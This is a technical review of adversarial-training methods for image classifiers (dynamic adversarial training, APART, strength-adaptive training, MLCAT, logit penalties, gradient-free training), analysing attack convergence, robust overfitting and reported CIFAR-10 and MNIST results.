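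### A convergence measure that shrinks with the gradient

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a way to check whether an attack search has finished. Write g for the input gradient at the current perturbation δ. Their measure is the largest first-order gain in loss that any other allowed perturbation δ′ could offer:

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle \delta'-\delta,\;g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle$$

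The second expression holds because the best δ′ moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The measure is zero when δ is already at that corner of the box or when the gradient is zero.

The inner product ⟨δ, g⟩ can't be lower than −ε‖g‖₁, because no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. Substituting this limit gives

$$0\le c(\delta)\le 2\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

A vanishing gradient therefore drives the measure to zero wherever the search is. Suppose a linear two-class model has a margin of 10 on an image, and the worst perturbation would lower the margin by 12. At the clean image, the loss derivative is 0.000045, so the measure c is 12 × 0.000045 = 0.00054. By this measure, the search looks almost finished, but it hasn't started, and the worst perturbation would raise the loss to 2.13.

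Dividing c by its upper bound would remove this flaw. The ratio is 0 at the corner the gradient points to, 0.5 at the clean image and 1 at the opposite corner, regardless of the gradient's length. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, which is more useful than a false sign of convergence.

In one test, low values of c went with strong attacks. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images and grouped the results by c, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss. Vanishing gradients would have produced low c with low loss, so they can't have been the main source of low values on these test images.

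The measure was also much higher at epochs 60 and 100 than at epoch 10, which is evidence against gradients vanishing on most images, because vanishing gradients would have lowered it. With PGD steps of ε/4, less than 30% of the distribution lay between 0 and 0.1 late in training. If this is a share of the training images, the upper bound implies that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient was at least 1.6 on at least 70% of them. The search had become harder to finish, and a curved surface explains that better than a small loss derivative.

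### Demanding better attacks later

Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded from these measurements that training needs well-converged attacks late but not early. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved final robustness. It also raised the share of attacks late in training with c between 0 and 0.1 to more than 35%.

Their method, dynamic adversarial training, makes the change gradual. At epoch t, the attack on an image stops once c falls to

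$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

where T′ is slightly less than the total number of epochs and c_max is roughly the average value for a weak attack such as FGSM. The limit reaches zero at epoch T′. From then on, every image gets the full number of steps unless its measure reaches exactly zero.

The flaw in the measure matters before that point. In the linear example, a sign step of ε/4 lowers the margin from 10 to 7, where c is 0.0082. If c_max is 0.5, the attack stops there, at a loss of 0.0009, for more than 98% of the schedule. Images that the network classifies confidently would therefore get the weakest attacks, even when adversarial examples exist.

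APART, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, strengthens the attack by training it along with the network. It keeps a starting perturbation for each image and updates it by gradient ascent. It also adds perturbations to the inputs of the network's internal blocks. The perturbation of block i is

$$\delta_i=\alpha_i\,\nabla_{x_i}L$$

where x_i is the block's input and α_i is a step size that gradient ascent adjusts during training. One forward and backward pass computes all these perturbations, and another updates the weights, the starting perturbation and the step sizes.

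The steps inside the network use raw gradients, so a larger learned step size α_i could make up for a smaller gradient. Most of the step sizes kept rising during training, but those of the first two blocks fell after ten epochs. The loss derivative multiplies the gradients of all blocks by the same factor, so its decline can't explain why step sizes rose in some blocks and fell in others.

APART's rule for learning step sizes also handles vanishing gradients poorly. To first order, the signal that raises the step size α_i is the product of two gradients, one from each pass. If the loss derivative falls tenfold, this signal falls a hundredfold. Meanwhile, a penalty on large step sizes continually lowers α_i. Because all images share the same step sizes, APART also can't lengthen the steps only for images with tiny gradients.

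APART was nevertheless fast and fairly robust. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. ATTA-10 is a ten-step method that reuses perturbations from the previous epoch.

| Training | Clean images | Twenty-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 20 |
| Method of Shafahi and colleagues, eight repeats | 81.64 | 47.37 | 62 |
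| Ten-step PGD | 82.05 | 47.43 | 133 |
| ATTA-10 | 82.10 | 49.03 | 140 |
| APART | 82.45 | 49.30 | 29 |

Accuracy against PGD fell to 46.35% without the perturbations inside the network, and to 48.40% without the learned starting perturbation. On a wide residual network, APART reached 51.10%, more than ten-step PGD training (47.12%) but less than ATTA-10 (54.33%). These tests used PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and random noise. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better check for gradient masking, especially because APART trains the network against steps that depend on the size of the gradient.

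### Fixing the loss and moving the budget

In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) start from the possibility that an attack with a fixed budget becomes weaker relative to the network as the network becomes more robust. They argue that training then favours defence against weak attacks at the expense of strong ones, which leads to robust overfitting.

Their attack therefore aims for a fixed adversarial loss ρ and lets the budget vary:

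$$\min_{\delta}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ge\rho$$

The search starts at the clean image with a perturbation budget of zero. If the loss is below ρ, the budget grows by a small amount τ and the attack takes up to K sign steps within it. This repeats until the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a maximum ε_max. An image whose loss is already at least ρ gets no perturbation, while a confidently classified image can use up to Kε_max/τ steps.

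The method becomes ordinary training on clean images when ρ = 0, and standard adversarial training with a budget of ε_max when ρ is very large.

The loss constraint also keeps the loss derivative away from zero at the end of a successful search. With ρ = 1, for example, 1 − p_y is at least 0.63 there. The derivative can still be tiny at the clean image, where the search starts, but this doesn't shorten the attack's steps because they use only the gradient's sign.

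The method can't tell whether a budget contains no adversarial examples or the attack failed to find one. If curvature misdirects the attack at a budget of 8/255, the loss stays below ρ and the method increases the budget, although a better search might have found an adversarial example within 8/255. Training would then use a larger change to the image than it needed. A larger budget also makes it less safe to assume that a perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows.

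Some networks can learn from larger perturbation budgets than others. With a fixed budget of 40/255, training collapsed for a ResNet-18, but a wide residual network learned normally. Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that their method avoids robust overfitting and improves both clean accuracy and robustness.

### Keeping the training loss above a floor

Another approach keeps the attack unchanged and stops the network from fitting attacked images too closely. Yu, Han and colleagues first tested which images cause robust overfitting by removing some of them from training at a budget of 8/255. Removing the small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, but removing the large-loss images didn't. The comparison is slightly uneven because they removed small-loss images from the beginning and large-loss images only later, for example from epoch 100. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became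 small after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

One explanation for the small losses on some images is that the network had become robust on them, so the attacks were too weak to be useful. In that case, there would be no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. But a search that stalled before finding one would also produce small losses. A long attack on these images would show which had happened.

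Discarding low-loss images reduces the training data, so Yu, Han and colleagues keep them and raise their loss instead. Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), sets a minimum loss, ℓ_min. Images with a higher loss contribute to the weight update as usual. For the others, one version changes the loss value and another perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss. Yu, Han and colleagues report that both versions eliminate robust overfitting and improve robustness.

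The version with weight perturbation keeps the model from becoming highly confident. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* reports that at epoch 200 the average probability of the true class on training data was about 0.4, and 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5. The average of 1 − p_y was therefore about 0.6, so the loss derivative had hardly begun to vanish. Adding cross-entropy on clean images to the objective raised clean accuracy, the true-class probabilities and the share of small losses, but lowered robust accuracy.

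*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorization of one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the true class and 0 to all others. Yu, Han and colleagues describe this as attributing the overfitting to images with large loss, which is the opposite of their own finding.

The two accounts lead to similar remedies for the input gradient, because softer labels would also limit the network's confidence. If the target for the true class is 0.9 and nine other classes share the rest equally, a perfectly fitted network has a margin of 4.4, and 1 − p_y stays at 0.1. The attack benefits only if it keeps using the one-hot label, because the gradient of the softened loss is zero once the network matches the soft label.

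### Smoothing the loss surface

If curvature weakens the attacks, training can penalize it. Vivek and Babu add a penalty to single-step training to reduce the distance between the logits for FGSM examples and those for examples from an iterative attack. They chose this penalty because the distance stayed small throughout PGD training but began to grow after about 8,000 iterations of FGSM training.

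Li and Spratling instead compare the logits of each clean image with those of its attacked version. Their penalty adds up only the largest 10% of the absolute differences in a batch, so it doesn't restrict the network over tiny ones. Both sets of logits are already available during training or take a single forward pass to compute, so the method needs no extra attack or second derivatives.

The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, at the most robust point in training and at the end. The distillation method trains the network on softened labels from two earlier versions of it, one trained normally and one adversarially.

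| Training | Best | End | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 41.77 | 34.19 | 0.047 |
| FGSM with logit penalty | 47.07 | 42.71 | 0.054 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.50 | 40.42 | 0.326 |
| Ten-step PGD with logit penalty | 48.73 | 45.11 | 0.337 |
| Ten-step PGD with distillation | 47.92 | 46.15 | 0.348 |

The logit penalty made FGSM training slightly more robust than ten-step PGD training, in about a sixth of the time. In PGD training, it also reduced the final curvature from 0.117 to 0.033 and the gradient norm from 30.90 to 18.03. Distillation lost less robustness by the end of training but reduced curvature less, to 0.050, so smoothness doesn't fully determine how much robust overfitting occurs.

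Li and Spratling found a further link between robust overfitting and the clean loss. In FGSM training, they subtracted a fraction of the clean loss from the adversarial loss so that the network would fit clean images less closely. Subtracting a larger fraction narrowed the gap between adversarial losses on training and test images.

Penalties on a network's outputs can also mask gradients. One competing method trains the network to give matching predictions for differently augmented versions of an attacked image, after rescaling the logits with a temperature of 0.5. Li and Spratling found that, with this setting, the network appeared more robust to PGD than it was. They therefore removed the rescaling and used AutoAttack for the comparison.

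### Training without input gradients

The slowdown can't occur if training doesn't search for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026) replaces the search with a penalty that needs no derivative with respect to the input.

The method uses the fact that, near a given image, a ReLU network is an affine function determined by which units are active. For each hidden layer, the method takes the difference between the layer's values after and before the ReLU. It passes this difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, which gives a vector φ in logit space. This vector approximates a direction in which small input changes can change the output strongly. Training then multiplies φ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the logits, and penalizes the network if its predicted class becomes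 less likely.

A test on an ordinarily trained MNIST network supports the choice of directions. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing seven matching directions in input space from its perturbations lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

Training took 12.7 seconds per epoch, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD, and required about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The next table shows percent accuracy against AutoAttack. The budget is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and all the adversarially trained networks were trained with a budget of 0.075.

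| Relative budget | Ordinary training | No input gradients | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The method matches PGD training only at small budgets, where even the ordinary network keeps more than 98% accuracy. Larger perturbations switch many units on or off, so the affine function at the clean image no longer describes the network. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.15, the network trained with this method had 12.57% accuracy, compared with 47.76% after 40-step PGD training. All the experiments used MNIST, and the method doesn't guarantee robustness.

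Confidence can also weaken this penalty, even though computing it involves no search. The penalty is a cross-entropy, and scaling up the last layer's weights enlarges φ and the logits together. If adding the multiple of φ doesn't change the predicted class, larger weights shrink the penalty without making the network less sensitive to its input. The training procedure rescales the penalty to 1% of the classification loss at every update, so it doesn't disappear relative to that loss, but both can still approach zero.
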